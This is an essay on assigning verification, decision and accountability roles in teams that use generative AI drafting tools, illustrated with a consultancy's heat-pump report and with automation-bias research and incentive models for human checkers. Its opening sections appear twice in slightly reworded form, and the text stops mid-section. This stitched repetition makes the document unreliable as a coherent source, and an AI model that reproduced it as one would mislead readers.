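# Role design in teams that use generative AI: who verifies, who decides and who answers for the result

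## The roles in a team that works with generative AI

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code or images in response to a written request. Teams use them for first drafts of reports, contracts, medical notes, software and other work that people used to write themselves. The output is often good but sometimes wrong, so someone has to check it, someone has to decide whether to use it, and someone answers for the result if an error reaches a client or a patient. Role design means assigning those jobs to particular people. The practical question is how much the assignment changes the number of errors that get through. Psychologists and engineers studied versions of that question in cockpits and control rooms decades before generative AI existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

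### Five roles, one report

Suppose a small consultancy is writing a report for a boiler manufacturer on whether to sell heat pumps in a neighbouring country. An analyst gives an AI drafting tool the brief and a folder of documents and gets back twenty pages. Page seven contains the claim that heat pump installations rose by 14% last year, with a reference to a table from the country's energy ministry.

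The *drafter* is the person or AI system that produces the first version, in this case the tool. The *verifier* is the person (sometimes another system) assigned to check the draft against evidence other than the draft itself. At the consultancy, a researcher does this by opening the ministry's table and looking for the 14%. Rereading page seven to see whether it sounds right and asking the tool whether it is sure don't count as verification. The researcher's *catch rate* is the share of real errors that she finds.

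The project manager is the *decision-maker*, with authority to accept, change or reject the work. Sometimes the ministry's figures and an industry association's figures disagree and the researcher can't tell which to believe. She then passes the question to a heating engineer whom the firm keeps on retainer, the *escalation point*. The *accountable person* is the partner who signs the report. She has to explain it to the manufacturer, and she bears the consequences if the manufacturer builds a factory on a wrong number. (Many workplaces have a "reviewer", a word that can mean the verifier, the decision-maker or both, and so leaves open whether the reviewer looked at any evidence.)

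One person can hold several of these roles. In a two-person firm, the analyst might write the prompt, check the figures and approve the text. That can work, but an analyst who wants to finish may be less willing to report that the draft needs another day.

A role can also be assigned to someone who doesn't perform it. The consultancy's project tracker has a column headed "facts checked", and the researcher's initials are in it. Suppose she had one afternoon for the whole report and spent it on wording and charts. The manager sees the initials and approves, then the partner sees the approval and signs. The report has now passed three people on its way from the tool to the client, and none of them has opened the ministry's table. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants, where managers made operators fill in a log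 to keep them attentive. She remarked that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

### Checking, stopping and answering

"The researcher is responsible for the figures" could mean that she has a duty to check them, that she has the authority to stop the report, or that she is liable if they are wrong. The duty to check is a task that she must do before the report goes out. The authority to stop is a power to hold the report back, whatever the deadline. Liability is a legal matter of who pays or takes the penalty afterwards, and it may fall on the firm as a company whichever employee slipped. (Some laws also impose duties of oversight on particular people or organisations.)

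At the consultancy, the researcher has the responsibility, but if she doubts something she can only leave a comment in the margin. The manager can stop the report but hasn't seen the ministry's table. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of mismatch between assigned responsibility and actual control a *responsibility gap*. It argues that accountability must rest with at least one agent who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome, and that a generative model cannot be that agent. By this standard, the consultancy has a gap even if everyone is diligent. It could close the gap by letting the researcher hold the report or by requiring the manager to look at the evidence.

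Accountability is broader than liability. The most usable definition comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens described it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever can call for the account: a superior, a court, a professional body, a journalist. The partner's forum is the manufacturer, and the researcher's is the project manager, though the manager may never ask. Bovens insisted that consequences must be possible, even if nobody imposes them, because without that possibility the actor is only passing on information. They can be informal, such as a damaged reputation. So the initials in the tracker don't amount to accountability unless someone can ask the researcher what she opened and her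 answer could have consequences for her.

Bovens also distinguished accountability from control, by which he meant "having power over". Control can work in advance, through orders or incentives, while accountability looks back at conduct. Accountability could still reduce errors if, as Bovens described, people foresee a negative judgement and adjust their conduct beforehand. Experiments are needed to show whether a verifier who expects questions finds more errors, and the answer may depend on what the questions are about. *Monitoring accountability* means being answerable for having checked the AI's output, rather than for the final result. A researcher who checked nothing has failed at monitoring even if every figure turns out to be right.

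Bovens described the "problem of many hands" in public bodies, where so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider can't tell who did what. The consultancy's client is in much the same position. The client can hold the whole firm to account, hold the partner at the top to account, blame any one member of the team for everything, or judge each person on his or her own contribution. Bovens thought individual judgement the fairest of these. It also needs the best records, since someone has to establish what the researcher checked and what the manager knew.

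Many teams record their roles in a RACI chart, a grid with tasks down the side and people along the top. Each cell holds a letter: R for responsible (does the task), A for accountable (answers for it, normally one person per task), C for consulted beforehand, and I for informed. For the task "check the figures", the researcher might get the R, the manager the A, the engineer the C and the partner the I. The chart helps expose tasks that nobody owns. It doesn't specify which evidence the researcher must open, how many hours she has, whether she can stop the report, or how doubtful a figure must be before she consults the engineer. It also records only who was assigned the check, so it doesn't show whether she did it.

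Mao and Keung's group proposed a fuller record for software projects, a table that links how a system behaves to the human roles around it, the responsibility gaps between them and the oversight requirements that follow. In a user study comparing this method with a standard way of writing requirements, experts rated the documents it produced higher on average on six of seven quality measures. However, most participants were students, the study did not involve a real industrial project, and better documents do not necessarily mean fewer errors.

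### What older automation research contributes

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that included eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce this list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at applying force quickly and precisely, doing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list is a rule for *function allocation*, the division of tasks between people and machines, that assigns each task to whichever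 does it better.

Several entries on the human side of the list would be hard to defend against a current language model. Fitts and his co-authors wrote that they could not foresee what future machines would do. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory that people automate tasks because machines perform them better. Critics object that it ignores motivation, fatigue and the organisation around the task. Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further and rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths, because handing a task to a computer creates new human strengths and weaknesses. I expect the consultancy to notice this quickly, because a researcher who used to write from sources she had read now checks twenty pages based on sources she hasn't read.

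## The roles in a team that works with generative AI

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code or images in response to a written request. Teams use them for first versions of work that people used to draft, such as reports, contracts, medical notes and software. The output is often good and sometimes wrong, so people have to check it, decide whether to use it and answer for the result if an error reaches a client or a patient. Role design means assigning those jobs to particular people. The practical question is how much this affects the number of errors that get through. Psychologists and engineers were studying versions of that question in cockpits and control rooms decades before generative AI existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

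### Five roles, one report

A small consultancy, for example, is writing a report for a boiler manufacturer on whether to sell heat pumps in a neighbouring country. An analyst gives an AI drafting tool the brief and a folder of documents and gets back twenty pages. Page seven contains the claim that installations rose by 14% last year, with a reference to a table from the country's energy ministry.

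The *drafter* is the person or AI system that produces the first version, here the tool. The *verifier* is the person (sometimes another system) assigned to check the draft against evidence outside the draft. At the consultancy, a researcher has that job, which means opening the ministry's table and looking for the 14%. Rereading page seven to see whether it sounds right isn't verification, and neither is asking the tool whether it is sure. Her *catch rate* is the share of real errors that she finds.

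The project manager is the *decision-maker*, with authority to accept, change or reject the work. Sometimes the ministry's figures and an industry association's figures disagree and the researcher can't tell which to believe. She then passes the question to a heating engineer whom the firm keeps on retainer, the *escalation point*. The *accountable person* is the partner who signs the report. She has to explain it to the manufacturer, and she bears the consequences if the manufacturer builds a factory on a wrong number. (Many workplaces have a "reviewer", a word that can mean the verifier, the decision-maker or both, and so leaves open whether the reviewer looked at any evidence.)

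One person can hold several of these roles. In a two-person firm, the analyst might write the prompt, check the figures and approve the text. That can work, but an analyst who wants to finish the job may be reluctant to report that the draft needs another day.

A role can also be assigned to someone who doesn't perform it. The consultancy's project tracker has the researcher's initials in the column headed "facts checked". Suppose she had one afternoon for the whole report and spent it on wording and charts. The manager sees her initials and approves the report, and the partner sees the approval and signs it, although none of the three has opened the ministry's table. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same problem in industrial plants. A classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them fill in a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they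 are."

### Checking, stopping and answering

"The researcher is responsible for the figures" could mean that she has a duty to check them, that she has the authority to stop the report, or that she is liable if they are wrong. The duty to check is a task that she must do before the report goes out. The authority to stop is a power to hold the report back, whatever the deadline. Liability is a legal matter of who pays or takes the penalty afterwards, and it may fall on the firm as a company whichever employee slipped. (Some laws also impose duties of oversight on particular people or organisations.)

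At the consultancy, the duty and the power belong to different people. The researcher has the duty, but if she has a doubt she can only leave a comment in the margin. The manager can stop the report but hasn't seen the ministry's table. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) call this kind of mismatch between assigned responsibility and actual control a *responsibility gap*. They hold that accountability must rest with at least one agent who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome, and that a generative model cannot be that agent. By this standard, the consultancy has a gap even if everyone is diligent. It could close the gap by letting the researcher hold back the report or by requiring the manager to look at the evidence.

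Accountability is a wider idea than liability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) offers a usable definition from public administration. It describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever can call for the account: a superior, a court, a professional body, a journalist. The partner's forum is the manufacturer, and the researcher's is the project manager, if the manager ever asks. Bovens holds that consequences must be possible, even if nobody imposes them, because otherwise the actor is only passing on information. They can be informal, such as a damaged reputation. So the initials in the tracker don't amount to accountability unless someone can ask the researcher what she opened and her answer could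 have consequences for her.

Bovens also distinguished accountability from control, which he described as "having power over". Control can work in advance, through orders or incentives, while accountability concerns past conduct. Accountability could still reduce the errors in a report because, on Bovens's account, people foresee a bad judgement and adjust beforehand. Whether a verifier who expects questions finds more errors has to be tested by experiment, and it may depend on what the questions are about. *Monitoring accountability* means being answerable for having checked the AI's output, rather than for the final result. A researcher who checked nothing has failed at monitoring even if every figure turns out to be right.

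Another difficulty is the problem of many hands. Bovens wrote about it in public bodies, where so many people handle a decision that an outsider can't tell who contributed what. The consultancy's client is in much the same position. The client can hold the firm as a whole accountable, hold the partner at the top accountable, blame any one member of the team for everything, or judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens thought the last option was morally the most adequate. It also needs good records, since someone has to establish what the researcher checked and what the manager knew.

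Many teams record their roles in a RACI chart, a grid with tasks down the side and people along the top. Each cell holds a letter: R for responsible (does the task), A for accountable (answers for it, normally one person per task), C for consulted beforehand, and I for informed. On the row "check the figures", the researcher might get the R, the manager the A, the engineer the C and the partner the I. The chart makes it easy to spot a task that nobody owns. It leaves out which evidence the researcher must open, how many hours she has, whether she can stop the report, and how doubtful a figure must be before she consults the engineer. It also doesn't show whether she actually checked the figures.

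Mao and colleagues proposed a fuller record for software projects, a table that links how a system behaves to the human roles around it, the responsibility gaps between them and the oversight requirements that follow. In a user study comparing this approach with an established method of writing requirements, experts gave the resulting documents higher average marks on six of seven quality measures. However, most participants were students, the study involved no real industrial project, and better documents do not necessarily lead to fewer errors.

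### What older automation research contributes

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that included eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the list. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely, performing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and calculating, and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list is a rule for *function allocation*, the division of tasks between person and machine,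 in which each task goes to whichever does it better.

Several entries on the human side of the list would be hard to defend now, given what current language models can do. Fitts and his co-authors allowed for this, writing that they could not foresee what future machines would do. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory that people automate because the machine performs better. Its critics object that it ignores motivation, fatigue and the organisation around the task. Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths, and Dekker argued that using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses. The consultancy's researcher, for example, used to write from sources she had read, and now checks twenty pages whose sources she hasn't read.

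Bainbridge's paper is about what is left for the person once the machine has the main task. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) explains that she uses "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem bigger. A designer automates a plant because operators are unreliable, then leaves the operator to monitor the automation and to call a more experienced colleague or take over when it fails. But nobody can stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which little happens. Skills fade without practice, so the operator who takes over may have become a novice again. The more experienced colleague may be just as out of practice, and so may anyone a team appoints as an escalation point but rarely calls on. And if the computer is there because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator has no good basis for judging those decisions.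 Bainbridge also cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators went on making the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

Three decades later, the review *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Not all of this applies to the heat-pump report. The half-hour limit comes from people watching for rare signals, and a researcher reading a draft is doing a different task. Bainbridge's argument about fading skill seems to apply better, because she reasoned that working knowledge develops only through use.

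By 2000, researchers wanted a finer description than "automated" or "manual". *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates the stage of work that a machine supports from the degree of control it has there. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the drafting tool, these would be collecting documents, comparing the figures in them, recommending that the manufacturer enter the market, and emailing the report to the client. The *level of automation* at each stage ranges from a person doing everything to a machine acting with no human involvement. Differences between the intermediate levels can matter a good deal to a busy manager. If the tool sends the report unless she objects within an hour, rather than only after she approves it, the report can reach the client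 before she has read it.

This scheme is more useful for describing an arrangement than for predicting how many errors will get through it. Drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies in process control, Jamieson and Skraaning report that human-factors models have shown little value in predicting performance there.

### Four ways a check goes wrong

*Automation bias* is relying on an automated output instead of checking the evidence oneself. For example, the researcher sees a footnote to the ministry's table and ticks the 14% without opening the table. This bias shows up as two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. If the tool highlights claims it rates as uncertain, the researcher may miss a wrong market share that has no highlight. A *commission error* is following an automated recommendation that other available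 evidence contradicts. The researcher makes this error if she accepts the tool's proposed change to "subsidy ended in 2024" while the ministry's page, open on her other screen, gives a later date.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, apply these terms to AI, though their main cases are cars, airliners and missile systems. They also describe how the British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters based on a faulty accounting system, despite substantial contrary evidence. Their comparison of the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS is more relevant to role design. They argue that training, doctrine and procedure can lead organisations to use the same technology in very different ways. This argument rests on case histories, without error rates, but it is a reason to look beyond the individual checker's attention.

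*Social loafing*, which can happen with or without AI, means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. If the consultancy assigns two researchers to check the figures, each may skim because the other is checking too. Two checkers may then do no better than one. An *independent check*, made without seeing the earlier checker's verdict, at least prevents the second researcher from copying it.

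### How a generated draft differs from a cockpit alarm

A stall warning in an aircraft is either on or off, and the crew can check it against the airspeed indicator. The drafting tool's output is open-ended. Any factual claim in the twenty pages may be wrong. The draft may also omit something important, such as a rule that will ban half the manufacturer's models next spring, and highlights in the text can't show what is missing.

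The draft is also fluent, so its errors are hard to see. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a false sentence from a language model has the same grammar and neat footnote as a true one. She thought that an operator facing a faster computer could only judge whether its decisions looked acceptable. A verifier who checks a draft that way will miss many errors, because fluent text tends to look acceptable.

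Often there is also nothing to check a claim against. The researcher can check the 14% against a table, but "Installers in the region are broadly receptive" may have no source she can open. She must then call some installers or delete the sentence, and verifying the claim takes about as much effort as doing the work from scratch.

Generative AI also produces text faster than anyone can read it. Suppose the tool writes 6,000 words in two minutes. Reading them takes about twenty-five minutes at an ordinary pace, and checking the sources for sixty factual claims, at five minutes each, takes five hours. If the manager then asks for a new version, the tool can produce one in another two minutes, with new claims. Unlike a flight crew, the consultancy can wait while the researcher checks the draft, but only if someone has budgeted those hours.

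## Models of layered checking, escalation and incentives

The consultancy's researcher needs five hours to check one report. Her manager could ask a colleague to check it too, let her send doubtful figures to the engineer, or change how the firm pays her to reward careful checking. Economists have simple models of all three options. The models show what would happen if people behaved in a given way, but experiments are needed to test whether they do.

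One example with illustrative figures covers most of the arithmetic. Over a year the tool writes 1,000 short drafts, and 50 of them contain a serious error. The researcher checks every draft. Her catch rate, *q*, is 0.8, so she finds 40 of the errors and misses 10.

### Adding another verifier

Suppose a colleague with the same catch rate also checks every draft, and his misses are independent of hers. He finds 80% of the 10 errors she missed, so 2 get through. With a catch rate of *q*, the share of errors that both miss is (1 − *q*)², which here is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

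Most of that improvement depends on the misses being unrelated. Two people who trained at the same firm, search the same databases and believe the same outdated fact will tend to miss the same errors. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both people miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is then

(1 − *q*)² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

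With *ρ* at 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, so 6 of the 50 errors get through. The colleague finds 4 of the researcher's 10 misses instead of 8.

Keeping the two apart stops the colleague from copying the researcher, but it doesn't bring *ρ* down to zero, because some errors are harder for everyone to find. Suppose 40 of the errors are easy, so that each person finds 95% of them, and 10 are hard, so that each finds 20%. The average catch rate is still 0.8. The researcher leaves 2 easy errors and 8 hard ones. Her colleague, working separately, finds nearly all of the remaining easy ones and a fifth of the hard ones, which leaves between 6 and 7 errors. That is slightly worse than the result with *ρ* at 0.5. A colleague who uses a different method should help more. For example, if she compares the draft with the ministry's table, he could recompute the growth rate from the industry association's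 sales data.

Sharing a task may also lower the effort that each person puts in. Call each one's catch rate under sharing *r*. The pair does better than the researcher alone, working at her full *q*, only if (1 − *r*)² is smaller than 1 − *q*. That means

*r* > 1 − √(1 − *q*)

which is 0.55 here. If sharing pulls both of them down from 0.8 to 0.6, they miss 8 errors between them, a gain of 2 for twice the reading. At 0.5 they miss 12 or 13, and the firm would have done better to leave the researcher on her own. These figures assume unrelated misses. With *ρ* at 0.5, each person's catch rate has to stay above 0.69. Experiments on loafing have measured how far effort really falls.

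The firm could instead give the colleague half of the drafts, so that each draft gets one reader with twice as much time. This catches more errors than double checking if the extra time lifts the catch rate above 0.96, or above 0.88 if the two readers' misses would have correlated at 0.5. Splitting the drafts could well be the better choice if the researcher misses errors because she runs out of time, but it helps little if she misses them because she doesn't know that the subsidy rules changed.

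### Good drafts that get blocked

Real verifiers sometimes reject sound drafts because they misread a table or distrust a correct figure, which the example has so far left out. Suppose each verifier rejects 10% of the 950 sound drafts. The firm must then decide how many approvals a draft needs.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares two extreme arrangements of fallible evaluators who each answer yes or no. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator in the chain approves it. In a *polyarchy*, any one evaluator can approve it. Their *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988) adds committees, which approve a project once enough members agree, and works out the best number of evaluators when each evaluation costs something. If the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated, the arrangements compare as follows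 for the 1,000 drafts.

| Who must approve | Bad drafts released | Good drafts blocked | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10 | 95 | 1,000 |
| Both of two | 2 | 181 | 1,865 |
| Either of two | 18 | 10 | 1,135 |
| Any two of three | 5 | 27 | 2,187 |

(The readings assume that nobody reads a draft whose fate is already settled. If both must approve, for example, the colleague skips whatever the researcher rejected.)

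Requiring both approvals stops 8 more bad drafts than a single verifier does, but also blocks about 86 more good ones. Leaving aside the extra reading, this is worthwhile if releasing an error does more than about eleven times as much damage as blocking a good draft. An error surely does that much damage in advice on building a factory, but probably not in the minutes of an internal meeting. The committee makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the single verifier, but requires more than twice as much reading.

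A firm can end up in the "either of two" row by accident. If the researcher rejects an analyst's draft and the analyst then gets the researcher's colleague to approve it, the firm is running a polyarchy. It then releases 18 errors, nearly twice as many as the researcher would have let through alone.

The figure of 2 for a hierarchy may also be too optimistic. Only 10 of the 865 drafts the researcher passes to her colleague are bad, so he sees an error rate of about 1.2% instead of 5%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in high-stakes fields, cites research showing that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If that applies to reading drafts, his catch rate will be below 0.8 because the researcher has already removed most of the bad ones.

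### When to pass a case up

The researcher can also ask the engineer about a draft that worries her. The engineer's time costs money, so the firm needs a rule for when to ask. It can derive one from a short comparison of costs.

Let *p* be the probability, after the researcher's own check, that a draft still contains a serious error. Let *L* be the loss if the error reaches the client and *c* the cost of the engineer's time. If the researcher releases the draft, someone may still catch the error before it does harm, with probability *r*₀. If she passes it up, that probability rises to *r*₁. Releasing the draft has an expected cost of *pL*(1 − *r*₀), and passing it up costs *pL*(1 − *r*₁) + *c*. Passing it up is therefore cheaper when

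*p* × *L* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) > *c*

The rule assumes that the firm wants the lowest expected cost, that the researcher's estimate of *p* is honest and roughly right, that the engineer never spoils a sound draft, and that the engineer is free.

The term in brackets is the extra chance that the engineer catches the error, not the engineer's general competence. An expert who would consult the same ministry table and raise no objection adds nothing. Neither does an expert whose knowledge has faded from lack of use, a problem Bainbridge described in control rooms.

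Suppose an error that reaches a client costs €20,000, an hour of the engineer's time costs €150, and the engineer catches 60% of the errors that would otherwise get out. An hour's review of a draft is then worthwhile if *p* is above 150 ÷ (20,000 × 0.6), or 1.25%. The 865 drafts that the researcher approves contain 10 errors, an average of 1.2%, so sending all of them to the engineer would cost slightly more than it saves. But the researcher can usually tell which drafts bother her. Suppose she has doubts about 100 of them, and puts the chance of an error at 15% for 20 drafts, 5% for 30 and 2% for 50. All 100 drafts are above the threshold. If she is right about the odds, they contain between 5 and 6 of the 10 errors, and the engineer would find about 3 of those in 100 hours.

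If the engineer has only 40 hours, the best use of them is to check all the 15% drafts and 20 of the 5% ones. An hour spent on one draft is now taken from another, so the cost of an hour rises from €150 to €600, the expected saving from checking a 5% draft (0.05 × 20,000 × 0.6). This raises the threshold from 1.25% to 5%, and the researcher should stop sending the 2% drafts. If she keeps using the old rule and the engineer checks drafts in the order they arrive, the engineer finds 1.3 errors on average, compared with 2.4 when the riskiest drafts are checked first. Checking all 100 drafts at 24 minutes each would find more than 2.4 only if the catch rate stayed above 44%.

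A threshold that was right when a team was small can therefore become wrong without anybody changing it. *Flow-by-Flow* gives a similar example with a review agency. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. At the consultancy, 10 released errors in 1,000 drafts would become 15 in 3,000. The paper also argues that handing the checking to another AI system doesn't remove the limit on human capacity, because a person still answers for the result and so someone has to check that system's work. Even if a person must be at the end of the chain, an AI check could still reduce the number of errors that reach them, provided it doesn't miss the same ones.

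A team can also use the AI system's confidence to decide which cases go to a person. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy in their study of fact-checking was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of sorting the cases. But a fact-checking system assesses one claim at a time, and a twenty-page draft contains dozens, so the consultancy would need a trustworthy confidence figure for each.

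### The price of looking for rare errors

The catch rate, which the arithmetic so far takes as given, depends on whether the researcher checks the drafts. Nobody sees whether she opened the ministry's table, and if the tool's drafts are nearly always right, she can skim them for months without being caught.

As an AI system becomes more reliable, a firm has to pay people more to keep checking it carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study operations at the Wharton School, call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes how firms may respond, even where a person and an AI together would produce the best work. They may delay adopting the better system, rely on the AI alone and accept an occasional failure, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

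A stripped-down calculation shows where the rising price comes from. Suppose the researcher earns a fee *w* for each draft and loses it if a serious error gets through. Checking a draft costs her effort worth *e*. If she skims, she loses the fee with probability *p*, here the share of all drafts that contain an error. If she checks, she loses it with probability *p*(1 − *q*), but she has spent *e*. Checking pays when the saving, *pqw*, is at least as large as the effort:

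*w* ≥ *e* ÷ (*pq*)

If checking a draft costs her €5 of effort, the fee has to be at least 5 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8), or €125. If a new version of the tool makes errors in only 5 drafts out of 1,000, the minimum fee rises to €1,250. Checking still costs her €5, but the fee is higher because the firm is paying to give her something to lose.

This version assumes that she cares only about money and effort, is indifferent to risk, and knows that every released error will be discovered. If only half are discovered, the fee doubles. It also assumes *limited liability*, meaning that the firm can withhold her fee but can't fine her beyond it. A firm that could fine her €1,250 would not have to pay her that much. A researcher who takes pride in accurate reports may check them for €5. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. That may be true,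 but the formula can't establish it because it is a claim about people.

The tenfold rise also depends on how the firm calculates pay. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a worker who chooses how much effort to put into correcting an AI's output. They prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. They treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of this theorem. They then consider any rule that rewards correct final results, including bonuses for a high overall score. The payment must still grow without limit as errors become rarer, but the lower bound grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p*. For a worker indifferent to risk, making errors ten times rarer adds a fixed amount to that bound instead of multiplying it by ten.

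The same theorem applies to ordinary spot checks. If the manager picks 50 finished drafts at random and pays the researcher according to how many are right, nearly all will be right whether or not the researcher checked them. Rewarding agreement with another verifier has the same problem, because two people who both accept the tool's text without checking it will always agree.

Economists have reached related results with different models. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, model investment projects in which people and AI do different tasks. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed when the worker shirks, so the worker needs higher pay to put in effort. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes both careless and careful work easier, but careless work more so. In their model, careful work always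 succeeds and careless work sometimes does. The firm can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for success.

To illustrate Fahn and colleagues' mechanism with invented numbers, suppose careful work costs the worker 10, careless work costs her 6, and careless work succeeds 75% of the time. Being careful costs her 4 more but removes a 25% risk of losing the bonus, so the bonus must be at least 16 to make care worthwhile. If AI cuts the costs to 8 and 2, the gap grows to 6 and the firm must offer a bonus of at least 24, even though the work has become easier. Fahn and colleagues conclude that firms may give up on careful work and redesign jobs around merely satisfactory output, with less verification and lower pay. In some cases, both the firm and the worker end up worse off than before AI.

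Small differences between verifiers can also have large effects. With a fee of exactly €125, the researcher checks. A colleague who finds checking slightly more tiring, an effort equivalent to €5.50 a draft, doesn't check at all, and released errors rise from 10 to 50. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes such jumps in a richer model, where the worker chooses whether to use the AI and how deeply to verify its output. Slight changes in her ability or the AI's can make her switch abruptly from doing the task herself to delegating and checking, or to delegating without checking. A manager who sees two equally productive employees may not know that only one of them opens the sources.

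Adding a second verifier makes the incentive problem worse if the two share the blame. Suppose the researcher and her colleague both lose their fees whenever an error gets out. Her check now matters only when he has missed the error, which happens one time in five. The fee needed to keep her checking therefore rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *q*), from €125 to €625, and he needs the same. If their misses correlate at 0.5, each needs €1,250, because she would also miss many of the errors he misses.

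Suppose the firm offers €300. The researcher is better off skimming if she expects her colleague to check, and he is better off checking if he expects her to skim. The firm then pays two verifiers, but only one checks. It can avoid this by recording their verdicts separately and withholding the fee only from a person who approved a bad draft. The required fee then falls back to €125. This is the individual accountability that Bovens favoured, and it likewise requires good records.

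### Bounties, planted errors and predictable failures

The most direct response to the paradox is to pay the researcher for each error she finds. For checking to pay, the bounty has to be €125 when 5% of drafts are wrong and €1,250 when 0.5% are. These figures are the same as before, but the firm's bill is different because it pays only when she finds an error. Over 1,000 drafts, it pays either 40 bounties of €125 or 4 bounties of €1,250, which is €5,000 in both cases. This doesn't contradict the negative result from Yin and colleagues, which covers pay that depends on whether the final version is right, because a bounty also depends on whether the tool's version was wrong.

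Bounties have practical drawbacks. If the AI is reliable, the researcher's income depends on the few errors she finds each year, and a cautious person would want extra pay for that uncertainty. Someone has to judge whether each claimed error is real and serious. The researcher also has a reason to call a doubtful figure an error, which blocks more good drafts. If she writes the tool's instructions as well, she earns more when they make the tool perform badly.

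Yin and colleagues propose instead that the firm plant a known error in a small share of the drafts and pay the researcher a bonus for each one she corrects. Her incentive to check then depends on how many errors the firm plants rather than how many the AI makes. With errors planted in 20 of the 1,000 drafts, the bonus has to be €312.50. She finds 16 of them and earns €5,000, however good the tool becomes. In Yin and colleagues' version, the firm announces the share of planted errors and the bonus in advance, and the worker chooses her effort before knowing which drafts contain them.

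The scheme works only if planted errors look like natural ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output or reusing earlier AI mistakes that people corrected. Reused mistakes are more realistic, but they require a stock of old ones. The method assumes that all workers are alike and that everyone knows how effort translates into accuracy. In tests on existing survey and protein data, it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 80% and 70%, respectively. Yin and colleagues calculated the human effort in those tests from their formula, so the savings don't show how real checkers would respond.

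Even without bonuses, planted errors also let the manager estimate the researcher's catch rate, which the manager can't otherwise see. Twenty planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. If the researcher finds 16, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove the 4 she missed before the drafts go to clients.

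Another option is to choose an AI system whose failures people can predict. Wharton's summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over AI that is equally reliable at everything. Suppose the firm knows that 45 of the 50 errors are in 100 drafts that convert figures from another currency. Nearly half of those drafts are wrong, so a fee of about €14 per draft, or €1,400 in total, is enough to make checking them worthwhile. The firm leaves the other 900 drafts unchecked. In all, 14 errors get through, 9 that the researcher misses and 5 in the unchecked drafts. When she had to check everything, 10 errors got through, but the fees came to about €125,000.

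The saving disappears if the firm is wrong about where the errors are, and a new version of the tool may make errors in new places. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its output. He also points out that making inspection quicker or easier will help. In the formula, halving the effort of a check halves the fee. A drafting tool that opened the ministry's table at the right row when the researcher clicked on the 14% might improve her vigilance as much as doubling her pay would.

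### Giving someone the decision

The right to decide can also motivate people. A researcher whose manager usually overrules her has little reason to spend an afternoon finding out which of two figures is right.

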